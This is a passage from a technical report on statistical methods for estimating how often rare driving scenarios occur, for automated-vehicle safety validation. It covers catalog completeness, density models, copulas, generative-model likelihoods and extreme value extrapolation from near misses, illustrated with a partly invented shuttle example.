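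Training adjusts the entries so that a second network can reconstruct the traffic from the chosen entry alone. It also moves rarely used entries toward the data so that they don't stay empty, and pushes the network to separate scenarios that lead to different maneuvers. Roßberg and colleagues trained codebooks with 64, 128 and 256 entries on 9,841 scenarios. The largest used 253 of its entries.

The table gives the number of scenarios required at 95% confidence. The second column is calculated directly for the imaginary type alone, using the rule of three (ln 20 / p).

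| Assumed p | Imaginary type alone | Hauer, highway, 15 types | Hauer, city, 30 types | Roßberg, 64 clusters | Roßberg, 128 clusters | Roßberg, 253 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 2,991 | 46,007 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,957 | 29,966 | 47,876 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,573 | 332,544 | 299,600 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

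When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the known ones, the simulation mostly reproduces the rule of three, so a type ten times rarer requires ten times as much data. (The 332,544 is about a tenth too high, since an exact calculation for that distribution gives about 299,600.) With 64 clusters, the 9,841 motorway scenarios are more than twice what is needed if p is 1 in 1,000, but a third of what is needed if p is 1 in 10,000. The recordings don't determine p, so the analyst has to choose it, which Hauer and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

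When known types are rarer than the imaginary one, the number of draws required depends on them instead. A cluster containing a single training scenario has a share of 1 in 9,841, and by the rule of three it takes about 29,500 draws to be 95% sure of seeing it, close to the 29,986 required with 128 clusters. Finer clusters contain fewer scenarios each, so they need more data, while a catalog with a single cluster would be complete after one scenario. Roßberg and colleagues note that this favors having as few clusters as possible, but warn that too few would group dissimilar scenarios together.

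The learned clusters have two further weaknesses as a test of completeness. First, every scenario goes to the nearest entry, however distant, so a car driving the wrong way down the motorway would join an existing cluster instead of counting as new. A maximum distance, beyond which a scenario starts a new type, would fix this, but someone would have to choose it. Second, Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes were about equally common. The cluster shares therefore don't give the frequencies on the road, which the coupon calculation needs.

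For a highway distribution with 45 types and 50,000 scenarios, the calculation by Hauer and colleagues shows that a type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more would have had a 99% chance of appearing. They concluded that there is a 99% probability that no such type remains undiscovered, which is a stronger claim than the calculation supports. The calculation also assumes that scenarios are independent and come from the right places. As they point out, more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios that occur in mountains.

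A simpler check does not need the assumed probability. The analyst fixes the list of types, then collects new data and counts the scenarios that fit none of them. If 50,000 new, independent scenarios all fit, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/50,000, or 0.006%, on the total probability of all types not on the list.

### Waiting until the densities settle

A dataset can contain every type of scenario and still show too little of the variation within each. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues at TNO had earlier proposed a measure of completeness for this problem in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (2019). They break scenarios into activities, such as braking or changing lane, and describe each recorded activity by a few numbers. They then estimate the density of those numbers by placing a small smooth bump at each recorded example and averaging the bumps. They consider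 the data complete enough when the expected squared difference between the estimated and true densities, summed over all values, falls below a chosen threshold.

Since nobody knows the true density, they approximate that error as

J(n) = (h⁴ / 4) × ∫ (∇²f̂)² + μ / (n × hᵈ)

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of parameters, h is the width of the bumps, f̂ is the estimated density, ∇²f̂ measures its curvature, and μ is a constant that depends on the shape of the bumps. The first term is the error from smoothing away real detail, which grows with wider bumps. The second is the random error from having few examples, which grows with narrower bumps or more parameters.

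The measure was tested on about 2,800 braking activities from 60 hours of driving by 20 people. Each activity had three parameters: average deceleration, change in speed and final speed. For a threshold of 0.003, about 800 examples were enough if average deceleration was independent of the other two parameters. If all three depended on one another, about 28,000 were needed, ten times the number available.

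They suggest a threshold of around 0.001 for studying edge cases accurately. Extending their fitted curves to that threshold gives roughly 54,000 examples with the independence assumption and 13 million without it. Such a long extrapolation is very rough, but it shows that the independence assumption can matter more than the amount of data.

The measure also gives little information about rare extremes. The density is close to zero for emergency braking, so even a large relative error there adds almost nothing to the total squared error. The method also can't detect a missing type, because it starts from activities that somebody has already defined. De Gelder and colleagues compare detecting missing types to the unseen species problem in ecology and leave it to later work.

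### Which unseen situations are hazardous

An unseen situation may be a brass band on the pavement or a person lying in the road. Missing mass includes both, but safety analysis mainly concerns the second. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the question under ISO 21448 is whether the "likelihood of encountering an unknown scenario leading to hazardous behaviour" is small enough.

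The missing mass is an upper bound on that likelihood, since only some unknown situations are hazardous. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, uses the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on the risk of an undiscovered error when testing has found none. For the shuttle, this bound is too loose to be useful. At 20 encounters an hour, a missing mass of 1.2% allows up to 0.24 unknown hazardous encounters an hour, or about 24,000 in 100,000 hours.

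Bubeck and colleagues narrow the estimate by counting only hazardous kinds. They were motivated by a power grid with more than 100,000 possible disturbances, too many to simulate in the time available, of which very few could cause a collapse. If engineers judged that six of the shuttle's 120 kinds seen once were hazardous, the estimated missing mass of hazardous kinds would be 6/10,000, or 0.06%. This estimate is much more useful than the 1.2% for all kinds, but it depends on the engineers recognizing hazards, and the margin guaranteed for every distribution is still 5 percentage points. If they judged none of the 120 hazardous, the estimate would be zero, which again would be weak evidence.

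Engineers could not work out what to test even from a precise figure for the hazardous missing mass. Pal and colleagues propose multiplying each state's probability by a weight for the harm it could cause, but people cannot assign a weight to a situation nobody has thought of. Their plug-in calculation adds nothing for a state missing from the sample, however dangerous that state is.

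## Estimating the frequency of combinations of conditions

A combination of conditions can be missing from the data even when each condition is common. The shuttle's developers recorded plenty of darkness, some rain and thousands of wheelchair users crossing, but hardly any clips show all three at once. An analyst can try to estimate how often the combination occurs from the frequencies of the individual conditions, which are based on far more clips.

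### Multiplying under independence

Suppose that 30% of the recorded clips show night, 5% show rain and 0.6% show a wheelchair user starting to cross. If these conditions were independent, meaning that none of them made another more or less likely, the analyst could simply multiply:

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.006 = 0.00009

The product is 9 in 100,000 clips, or 324 crossings in 10,000 hours, about four times the weighted count of 82.

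In other cases the product is too low. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, notes that mornings and evenings, when the sun is low, tend to be foggier than midday. Suppose that there is fog 2% of the time and the sun is low 10% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.2% for the combination. If fog occurred only while the sun was low, the true figure would be 2%, ten times as high.

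The frequencies of the separate conditions hardly limit how often they occur together. A combination can't be more common than its rarest condition, and it may never occur. For the shuttle, that allows anything from zero to 21,600 crossings.

The shuttle's fourfold error is the net result of two errors in opposite directions. Most of its dark hours fall in winter, which is also the wet season, so night and rain occur together more often than chance would suggest. But wheelchair users seldom go out on rainy nights. These invented figures agree with the totals above:

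| Conditions | Share of clips | Crossings per clip |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 68.6% | 0.0077 |
| Rainy day | 1.4% | 0.0023 |
| Dry night | 26.4% | 0.0025 |
| Rainy night | 3.6% | 0.00063 |

Under the independence assumption, rainy nights make up 1.5% of clips instead of 3.6%, which is too low by a factor of 2.4. The assumed rate of 0.006 crossings per clip on those nights is too high by a factor of 9.5. Correcting only the first error would move the product of the two estimates further from the truth, to about ten times the weighted count.

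The weighted count is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.0024 to 0.035 crossings an hour. The product, 0.032 an hour, lies just inside that interval, so the 24 matches alone are not enough to rule out independence.

### Conditional probabilities and Bayesian networks

A product of conditional probabilities is correct whatever the dependence:

P(night, rain, crossing) = P(night) × P(rain | night) × P(crossing | night, rain)

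For the shuttle this is 0.3 × 0.12 × 0.00063, or 2.3 in 100,000. The formula allows each factor to come from the best available source. The shuttle's clock gives the first, and a rain sensor or weather archive gives the second. The last factor still depends on rare clips.

Only the third factor requires people to watch video, and only from rainy nights. The archive holds 129,600 such clips, or 360 hours, which three annotators could watch in about a month. If they found 82 crossings, the exact interval would be 0.0065 to 0.010 per hour, before allowing for crossings that cluster on the same evenings. This interval is much narrower than the earlier one and takes about as much labeling effort as the original 120,000 clips.

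If the recordings contained no rainy nights, the analyst would need an assumption, such as that rain deters wheelchair users as strongly by night as by day. In the table, rain cuts daytime crossings from 0.0077 to 0.0023 per clip. Applying the same ratio to dry nights gives 0.0025 × 0.0023 / 0.0077, or about 0.00075 crossings per clip on rainy nights. If a weather archive shows that rainy nights make up 3.6% of the time, the estimate is 97 crossings in 10,000 hours. This is close to 82 because the invented figures roughly satisfy the assumption. The assumption may not hold for real behavior, for instance if a clinic's late session brings people out whatever the weather.

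A Bayesian network extends this to many conditions. It is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each condition to those that depend directly on it, and nothing can depend on itself through a loop. Each condition has a table of its probabilities given its "parents", the conditions whose arrows point to it. The probability of any full combination is the product of the matching entries:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = product of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

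For the shuttle, arrows might run from season to darkness and to rain, and from darkness and rain to the crossing. With four seasons and yes-or-no values for the rest, the tables need 15 separate numbers, whereas a table of every combination would need 31. The diagram needs fewer numbers because it has no arrow between darkness and rain or from season to the crossing. It therefore assumes that within a season it rains as often by night as by day, and that season has no further effect on crossings once darkness and rain are known. The second assumption would fail if icy pavements kept wheelchair users at home on dry winter nights.

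Season is a common cause of darkness and rain. Both are more common in winter, but darkness doesn't cause rain. Wiesbrock adds season, time of day and temperature to a weather model for the same reason, although only rain, visibility, wind and the position of the sun directly affect the camera system under test.

Larger networks are hard to maintain. If a crossing depended on ten yes-or-no conditions, its table would have 1,024 rows, and each row would need enough clips to estimate a probability. Splitting "rain" into light and heavy would mean revising every table that uses it. Wiesbrock proposes that engineers provide only the frequency of each condition on its own, which is available from sources such as weather services, and a rough description of each dependence. An algorithm then fills in the tables.

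The simplest kind of description is a logical rule, such as that it doesn't snow in warm weather. If snow fills 2% of the time and warm weather 60%, independence would give 1.2% for warm snow. The rule moves all the snow into the cold 40%, where its probability becomes 5%. A description can also be a curve, such as F(t) for the usual temperature at time of day t. Among all joint distributions p(T, t) that keep the known frequencies of temperature and time, the algorithm picks the one that minimizes

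sum over all T and t of |T − F(t)| × p(T, t)

This puts as much probability as possible close to the curve. A noise setting then loosens the link, up to complete independence.

This is much easier than filling in hundreds of rows, but the algorithm can't make up for missing evidence. For the shuttle, the noise setting could put rainy nights anywhere from 1.5% of clips (if darkness and rain are independent) to 5% (if all the rain falls at night), so someone still has to measure the data to find that the share is 3.6%. Wiesbrock says that engineers can check such settings against data, for example with correlation tests.

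The records used to build a network also determine what its probabilities mean. *Intersection Two-Vehicle Crash Scenario Specification for Automated Vehicle Safety Evaluation* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2022) builds a network from US records of two-vehicle crashes at intersections between 2016 and 2018. The network gives the distribution of weather, lighting and driver behavior for a given type of crash. These are frequencies among crashes, not in driving overall. If it rains 5% of the time and rain doubles the risk of a crash, about 9.5% of crashes will happen in rain.

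A network can also include what happens after exposure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) presents a generic network that links the rate of a scenario to the vehicle's behavior, then to a collision and an injury. Where the numbers are uncertain, the paper calls for cautious estimates or for splitting the scenario into smaller ones.

### Densities for speeds and distances

Night and rain can be yes-or-no conditions, but speed and distance vary continuously, so no two crossings have the same values. Dividing speed and distance into ranges soon leaves too few clips in each range to estimate its frequency. The usual alternative is to fit a probability density to the clips and integrate it over the hazardous region.

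Suppose the shuttle needs half a second to react and can brake at 4 m/s² on a wet road. At a speed of v meters per second, it needs 0.5v + v²/8 meters to stop, or 17.5 meters at 10 m/s (36 km/h). A crossing is hazardous even with perfect detection if the person enters the road closer than that. If f(v, d) is the joint density of speed and distance when a crossing begins, then

P(too close to stop | crossing) = ∫∫ f(v, d) dd dv, over all v and d with d < 0.5v + v²/8

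In practice, analysts draw a large number of speed–distance pairs from the fitted density and calculate the share that fall in the region. If 3% do, the rate of such crossings at night in rain would be 0.0082 × 0.03, or about one every 4,000 hours.

Speed and distance have to be modeled together because drivers slow down near busy crossings. Multiplying separate densities would overestimate how often high speed occurs at short distance. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk of Automated Driving Systems* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) compares two ways of fitting a joint density.

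Kernel density estimation, which TNO's completeness measure used for braking, averages smooth bumps placed at the recorded examples. With N examples xᵢ, d parameters, and bumps of shape K (usually a Gaussian curve) and width h, the density is

f(x) = sum of K((x − xᵢ) / h) / (N × hᵈ)

A common way to choose h is to leave out each example in turn, calculate the density at that point from the others, and pick the h with the highest average log density.

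The width of the bumps strongly affects the estimated probability of rare extremes. Suppose the shortest of 100 recorded distances is 12 meters, the others are much longer, and the analyst wants the probability of a distance below 10 meters. No recorded distance is that short, so the estimate comes entirely from the smoothing. A bump with a standard deviation of one meter puts 2.3% of its area below 10 meters, and dividing by the 100 recordings gives a probability of 0.00023. A standard deviation of two meters puts 16% there and gives 0.0016, seven times as much.

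A normalizing flow starts from a simple distribution and bends it into shape:

1. Take a random point z from a standard Gaussian distribution with as many dimensions as there are parameters.
2. Turn it into a set of parameters x = g(z), where g is a neural network designed so that its inverse g⁻¹ is easy to calculate.
3. Calculate the density of x as p(x) = p_z(g⁻¹(x)) × |det ∂g⁻¹/∂x|, where p_z is the Gaussian density.
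4. Adjust the network until the recorded examples have the highest possible average log density.

The determinant in step 3 corrects for stretching. In one dimension, if g doubles every length, the same probability covers twice the range, so the density halves. Several such transformations in a row can produce very complicated shapes. Flows generally handle many parameters better than kernels do, because the kernels' bumps around individual examples leave more empty space as dimensions are added.

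### A fortyfold disagreement about collisions

De Gelder and colleagues tested both methods on 2,916 cut-ins from highD, the German motorway recordings. In a cut-in, a car from the next lane moves in front of the vehicle under study. They described each cut-in by four parameters: the initial speed of the vehicle under study, the other car's forward speed, its sideways speed, and the starting distance between the two.

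The kernel model used Gaussian bumps, with a width chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation. The flow had four layers. De Gelder and colleagues trained it on 80% of the data it was given and used the other 20% to check the fit. They started training from four random settings and kept the best result. They ran the experiment 50 times at each of several data sizes, from 292 cut-ins up to all 2,916.

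The first measure was the average log density each model gave to cut-ins that were not used to fit either model. Flows did better overall. Kernels were slightly ahead with 10% of the data, but with more than 30%, the middle half of the flow results lay entirely above the middle half of the kernel results.

Collisions usually happen at unusual values, so de Gelder and colleagues also scored the models on extreme cut-ins only. They counted a cut-in as extreme if no other held-out case was larger in all four parameters, or none was smaller in all four. On these cut-ins, kernels did significantly better with up to 40% of the data, and the two methods were about equal with more data.

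To estimate the risk, they then drew cut-ins from each density and simulated how a cautious driver model would respond. They did 10,000 plain runs and another 10,000 that concentrated on dangerous cases and were reweighted to correct for that (importance sampling). The collision probability was roughly 40 times as high with the kernel density as with the flow.

The true probability is unknown, so we can't tell which estimate is closer. Kernels may put too much probability in the tails, since the bump around each example spreads beyond the data, and flows may put too little there. Both estimates were higher with less data. For kernels at least, this is partly because the method uses wider bumps when there are fewer examples.

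The flows fit the data better overall, but they may still misestimate the probability of the rare cut-ins that lead to collisions. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 cut-ins lies in the region where collisions happen, and a model gives that region a fortieth of its true probability. The average log density of new data would fall by only 0.0001 × ln 40, or about 0.0004, and a sample of 2,916 cut-ins would usually include none from the region.

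The test on extremes is more relevant but still indirect. A car with the highest sideways speed in the data counts as extreme even if it cuts in 100 meters ahead, where it endangers nobody. A model could score well on such cases and still be wrong about fast approaches at short distances.

Agreement between repetitions is weak evidence too. The 50 kernel estimates made with all the data were almost identical, but only because each repetition fitted the same density to the same 2,916 cut-ins. The flow results still varied because training started from random settings. An analyst would have to refit the kernel estimate to resampled data to see how much it depends on the sample.

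Fitting the full dataset took 1.6 seconds with kernels and about 95 seconds with flows. This difference is trivial for a safety analysis, so an analyst can run both and report both results. If the two estimates differ fortyfold, the result depends mostly on the choice of model, and the analyst needs either more data from near the hazardous region or a method made for tails, such as the extreme value models in the next section.

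### Copulas

A copula separates how each parameter varies on its own from how the parameters depend on one another. It rests on a theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959. For parameters with cumulative distributions F₁ to F_d, the joint distribution can always be written as

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

where C, the copula, contains all the dependence. In terms of densities, with uⱼ = Fⱼ(xⱼ),

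f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₁(x₁) × … × f_d(x_d) × c(u₁, …, u_d)

The first part is the product that would hold if the conditions were independent, and c corrects it for their dependence. Rainy nights were 2.4 times as common for the shuttle as they would be if rain and night were independent, and c is the same kind of ratio at each point of a continuous range.

The simplest common choice, the Gaussian copula, allows only one overall pattern of dependence. It can't represent data in which, say, short distances go with low speeds in traffic jams but with high speeds when drivers tailgate. Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models*, therefore took the dependence from a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of several Gaussian distributions. Their method works as follows:

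1. Estimate the density fⱼ and cumulative distribution Fⱼ of each parameter separately. They used kernels.
2. Convert each recorded value to a rank between 0 and 1, uⱼ = Fⱼ(xⱼ).
3. Set up a Gaussian mixture with joint density ψ and, for each dimension, density ψⱼ and cumulative distribution Ψⱼ. Convert the ranks to its scale with zⱼ = Ψⱼ⁻¹(uⱼ).
4. Calculate the correction c = ψ(z₁, …, z_d) / (ψ₁(z₁) × … × ψ_d(z_d)).
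5. Adjust the mixture's weights, means and covariances until the model fits the recorded combinations as well as possible.

They tested it on reports that Mercedes-Benz customers' cars send, with the owner's consent, when an assistance system detects a critical situation. The first dataset had 13,613,530 cases in which the car ahead braked hard, each described by four parameters: initial speed, time gap, sideways offset and the other car's deceleration. The second had 4,111,855 cases of sudden deceleration, each described by five: the two speeds, the distance, the maximum deceleration and how quickly it built up.

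The mixture copula had four components. For a fair comparison, Reichenbächer and colleagues gave an ordinary Gaussian mixture enough components to take about as long to train, which meant 12 for the first dataset and 10 for the second. They also scored each model by its Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly the least effort needed to move the generated cases onto the real ones, so a lower score is better.

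| Model | Hard braking: log-likelihood | Hard braking: Sinkhorn | Deceleration: log-likelihood | Deceleration: Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | −6.86 | 0.542 | −9.37 | 1.65 |
| Gaussian copula | −7.17 | 0.511 | −12.03 | 11.8 |
| Gaussian mixture copula | −6.79 | 0.436 | −9.62 | 1.69 |

The mixture copula was best on hard braking and slightly behind the ordinary mixture on deceleration. The plain Gaussian copula did very badly on deceleration, where its typical density was about a tenth of the other models'. On hard braking, it came last by log-likelihood but second by Sinkhorn distance, so the ranking depends partly on the measure. Both measures average over all cases, so they can miss errors in rare extremes, as in the comparison of flows and kernels.

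The fitted densities also describe only critical situations, because the cars reported nothing else. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the analyst can correct for this using the overall frequency of such reports. If a car sent one report per 1,000 km and the model assigned 2% of reports to a hazardous region, the estimated exposure would be one hazardous situation per 50,000 km. This estimate omits any dangerous situation the assistance system failed to detect.

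The method handles only continuous parameters so far. An analyst could fit a separate copula for rainy nights, but for wheelchair crossings they would have to estimate a joint density from only 24 clips.

### Why a generative model's likelihood is not a frequency

Flows can also model whole images, with every pixel as a parameter, and a language model assigns a probability to any text. The number such a model returns for a picture of a wheelchair user at night in rain isn't the frequency of that situation, so it can't replace an estimate made from tags and parameters.

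One reason is that the number refers to a single image. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues noted in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that a density becomes a probability only when it is integrated over a region. Here the region contains every possible image of such a crossing, from every angle and with every kind of coat, and nobody can write down its boundaries.

For text, the likelihood a model assigns is a true probability, but it is the probability of the exact wording. If each word of a 20-word request had a probability of one in ten given the words before it, the whole request would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. People might still make the same request, worded in different ways, in one conversation out of a thousand. A longer version would have a lower probability still, even if users preferred it.

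Likelihoods don't even rank images reliably. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, and then scored photos of house numbers, which weren't in its training data. New CIFAR-10 photos averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, one per color value, so a typical house number had a likelihood about 10⁹⁹⁰ times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 photo. Two other types of generative model showed the same pattern. A flow trained on house numbers, however, didn't assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photos.

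Several explanations followed. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images get higher likelihoods. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that a distribution's most probable points can be far from its typical samples. A standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its center, but nearly all its samples lie about 55 units away because there is much more volume at that distance. They proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value instead of whether it is high.

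Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that a region's probability mass equals its density times its volume. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) If one-millionth of the probability lies in a region ten million times smaller than the rest, the density there is ten times as high, yet the model almost never generates anything from it. This explains why Glow assigned such high density to images of house numbers but didn't generate them. To detect such thin regions, they estimate the local number of dimensions around an image.

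*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) showed that a better model wouldn't solve the problem, because density depends on the scale used to record the data. Suppose the shuttle's speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10 m/s, so the density is the same at every speed. If the same data are recorded as braking distance, v²/8, the density is five times as high at 2 m/s as at 10 m/s. The probability of a speed between 9 and 10 m/s is one in eight on either scale. Le Lan and Dinh proved that a suitable change of scale can make every point equally dense, or rank the points by density in almost any order. It doesn't change the probabilities of regions, so the integrals over hazardous regions earlier in this section are valid.

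Newer image models also assign high likelihood to simple images. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models, now the standard image generators, assign the highest likelihood. It found cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. For a model trained on faces, likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) kept the 10,000 most likely of 12,000 generated images and found that this strongly favored simple pictures with clean backgrounds.

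The model in *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) shows the opposite pattern, giving sharper images higher densities than blurrier ones. Newer methods such as *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (2025) learn normalized densities directly, which makes scores easier to compare across images, but the scores are still densities of individual images.

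Likelihoods from driving data don't measure danger either. *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a flow's scores only partly matched simple rules that marked events such as hard acceleration as critical. The flow was most useful for finding maneuvers that were unusual for the road but involved no violent movement.

The likelihood a model assigns to a text depends partly on the text's length and simplicity. A common way to cancel much of this effect is to divide the likelihood under a model of the expected data by the likelihood under a model of other data. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) describes several versions of this ratio, which can help to flag unusual requests. However, the ratio compares two models on one text, so it doesn't measure how many users will send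 something similar.

A generative model can still help if the analyst uses it to produce samples. The share of generated clips that show a situation estimates the integral that nobody can write down:

P(situation) ≈ number of generated clips that show it / number generated

At the weighted estimate of 2.3 in 100,000, a million generated clips would contain about 23 in which a wheelchair user crosses at night in rain, and someone would have to find them without too many false matches. The model would also reproduce the frequencies of its training data. If the shuttle's developers trained it on the 120,000 clips they kept without weighting them, it would show these crossings about nine times too often.

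## Extrapolating from milder cases to rarer ones

Some situations on a hazard list are extreme versions of events in the data. The shuttle's recordings may not show anyone stepping out too late for braking to help, but they probably show many people who stepped out late but whom the shuttle avoided. If such near misses become steadily rarer as they become more severe, an analyst can extend the trend to estimate how often the worst case happens. Ordinary cases dominate the fit when a density is fitted to all the data, so its estimates for extreme cases are unreliable, as the fortyfold disagreement between kernels and flows showed.

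Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that models only the most extreme values. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) gives the example of a coastal barrier. Engineers may have only ten years of sea-level readings but need a barrier that lasts for 100 years, so they extrapolate from the highest recorded levels to levels that nobody has seen.

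### Fitting the tail

The usual method has five steps:

1. Choose a severity measure with a known critical value. One example is the brake threat number, which is the deceleration needed to avoid a collision divided by the hardest deceleration the vehicle can manage. At 1 or above, braking alone can't prevent the collision.
2. Take the highest value from each encounter, so that each event counts once.
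3. Choose a threshold u and keep only the values above it.
4. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which these values exceed u.
5. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often the critical value x will be exceeded.

The formula for the last step is

P(X > x) = (share of values above u) × (1 + ξ × (x − u) / σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how quickly the tail falls off just above the threshold, and the shape ξ determines what happens further out. If ξ is positive, the probability falls slowly and very extreme values remain possible. If ξ is zero, the bracket becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ). If ξ is negative, values beyond u + σ/|ξ| are impossible. The method works because, for a very wide class of distributions, the values above a high enough threshold approximately follow this formula, much as averages of many independent values approach a normal curve.

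Suppose the shuttle's logs give a brake threat number for each of the 4,100 pedestrian crossings at night in rain. No value reaches 1, but 200 are above 0.4. A fit to these 200 values gives a shape of 0 and a scale of 0.08. The chance that a value above 0.4 exceeds 1 is e^(−0.6/0.08), or 0.00055. Multiplying by 200 gives 0.11 events in 10,000 hours, or one in about 90,000 hours.

This result depends heavily on the shape. With 200 values, the standard error of the shape is about 0.07, so shapes of 0.1 and −0.1 would also be compatible with the data:

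| Shape | Best scale for that shape | Chance of exceeding 1, given a value above 0.4 | One event in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.0023 | 21,000 hours |
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.00055 | 90,000 hours |
| −0.1 | 0.088 | 0.000011 | 4.7 million hours |

The estimate covers all pedestrians. Wheelchair users made 82 of the 4,100 crossings, or 2%. If their crossings are no more dangerous than other people's, the middle estimate for them is one event in about 4.5 million hours. That assumption is doubtful, because the detector may recognize a wheelchair user later than someone on foot.

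The severity measure also determines whether the extrapolation estimates only exposure. Extrapolating rainfall from 10 to 50 mm an hour does, since the weather doesn't depend on the shuttle. The brake threat number depends partly on how the shuttle drives, so an estimate extrapolated from it already includes some of the shuttle's failures, and multiplying that estimate by a failure rate could count them twice.

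### Choosing the threshold

Ordinary driving biases the estimate if the threshold is too low, but raising it too far leaves few values and makes the estimate very uncertain. Analysts usually refit the model at a series of thresholds. Where the generalized Pareto formula holds, raising the threshold leaves the shape ξ unchanged and changes the scale by ξ times the increase. With a shape of 0.1, for example, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 should increase the scale from 0.072 to 0.082. The best choice is the lowest threshold above which the fits follow this pattern.

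The plot of the shape parameter against the threshold is often jagged, and Åsljung (2022) notes in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* that choosing a threshold often relies on experience. Another check is to compare the fitted curve with the largest recorded values, since a curve that doesn't match those is a poor guide to larger ones.

### Rear-end collisions estimated from near misses

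Extrapolations are difficult to verify because the data don't contain the events being predicted. Researchers from Chalmers University of Technology and the Swedish car industry avoided this problem by studying cars with human drivers, for which crash statistics exist. Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2018) report in *TRUST-ME* that test drivers covered about 250,000 km, mainly in Germany and Sweden, in cars with a forward-facing radar and camera.

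The researchers compared the brake threat number with time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current acceleration. They took peaks at least 30 seconds apart, about 130,000 for the brake threat number and 140,000 for time to collision, and checked the 600 most extreme of each on video. They then used three automatic rules to choose thresholds. As a benchmark, they calculated from 2014 German statistics that a driver causes about one rear-end collision every 3.85 million km.

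| Measure | Threshold | Peaks beyond it | Shape | Estimated distance between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake threat number | 0.337 | 176 | −0.09 | Far longer than the benchmark |
| Brake threat number | 0.190 | 3,477 | 0.13 | Shorter than the benchmark |
| Brake threat number | 0.170 | 5,429 | 0.10 | 3 million km |
| Time to collision | 2.43 to 2.48 seconds | 974 to 1,104 | −0.17 to −0.19 | No collision ever |

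All three 90% intervals for the brake threat number included the benchmark. The estimates based on time to collision implied that these drivers would never cause a rear-end collision, even at the pessimistic end of the interval. Nilsson and colleagues explain that the same time to collision can mean different levels of danger. A car closing at 2 m/s with one second left is 2 meters away and needs to brake at only 1 m/s². At 20 m/s with one second left, it needs to brake at 10 m/s², slightly more than the maximum braking they assumed. Most of the "extreme" values of time to collision came from slow traffic, where stopping is easy.

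This is good evidence for preferring the brake threat number, but weaker evidence that its estimates are accurate. The threshold of 0.170 came closest to the benchmark, but its curve fitted the most severe peaks poorly. The threshold of 0.337 fitted those peaks better and predicted far fewer collisions. The lower prediction may be right, because trained and rested test drivers should crash less than average. An analyst assessing a new automated vehicle would have no crash statistics to help choose between the two thresholds.

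The choice of threshold also affects how much the method reduces the driving needed. The 0.337 threshold gave 95% confidence that collisions are more than 3.74 million km apart on average. Reaching the same conclusion by counting collisions would take 11.2 million km of driving without a collision, 45 times the distance driven. With the 0.170 threshold, the lower limit is 1.22 million km, and counting collisions would take about 15 times the distance driven.

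Near misses must also be milder versions of the event being estimated. Nilsson and colleagues describe an earlier analysis by Jonasson and Rootzén, which used data from a large American driving study and estimated a collision rate 175 times lower than the actual one. Nearly all the collisions happened in slow-moving traffic, while the near misses came from free-flowing traffic. Only 29 near misses had usable radar data, and the severity measure was time to collision. That measure worked well in a simulator study of overtaking by Azevedo and Farah, probably because it directly measures the time a driver has left to finish the maneuver.

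No severity measure can reveal a cause that produces collisions without near misses, such as a driver's heart attack or the failure of a control unit, which are the Chalmers researchers' examples. For the shuttle, the most worrying case is a person the detector misses entirely. If the analyst calculates the brake threat number from the detector's own output, there will be no number for that crossing, and the extrapolation will leave out the failures the analyst wants to know about. An independent sensor would have to supply the distances.

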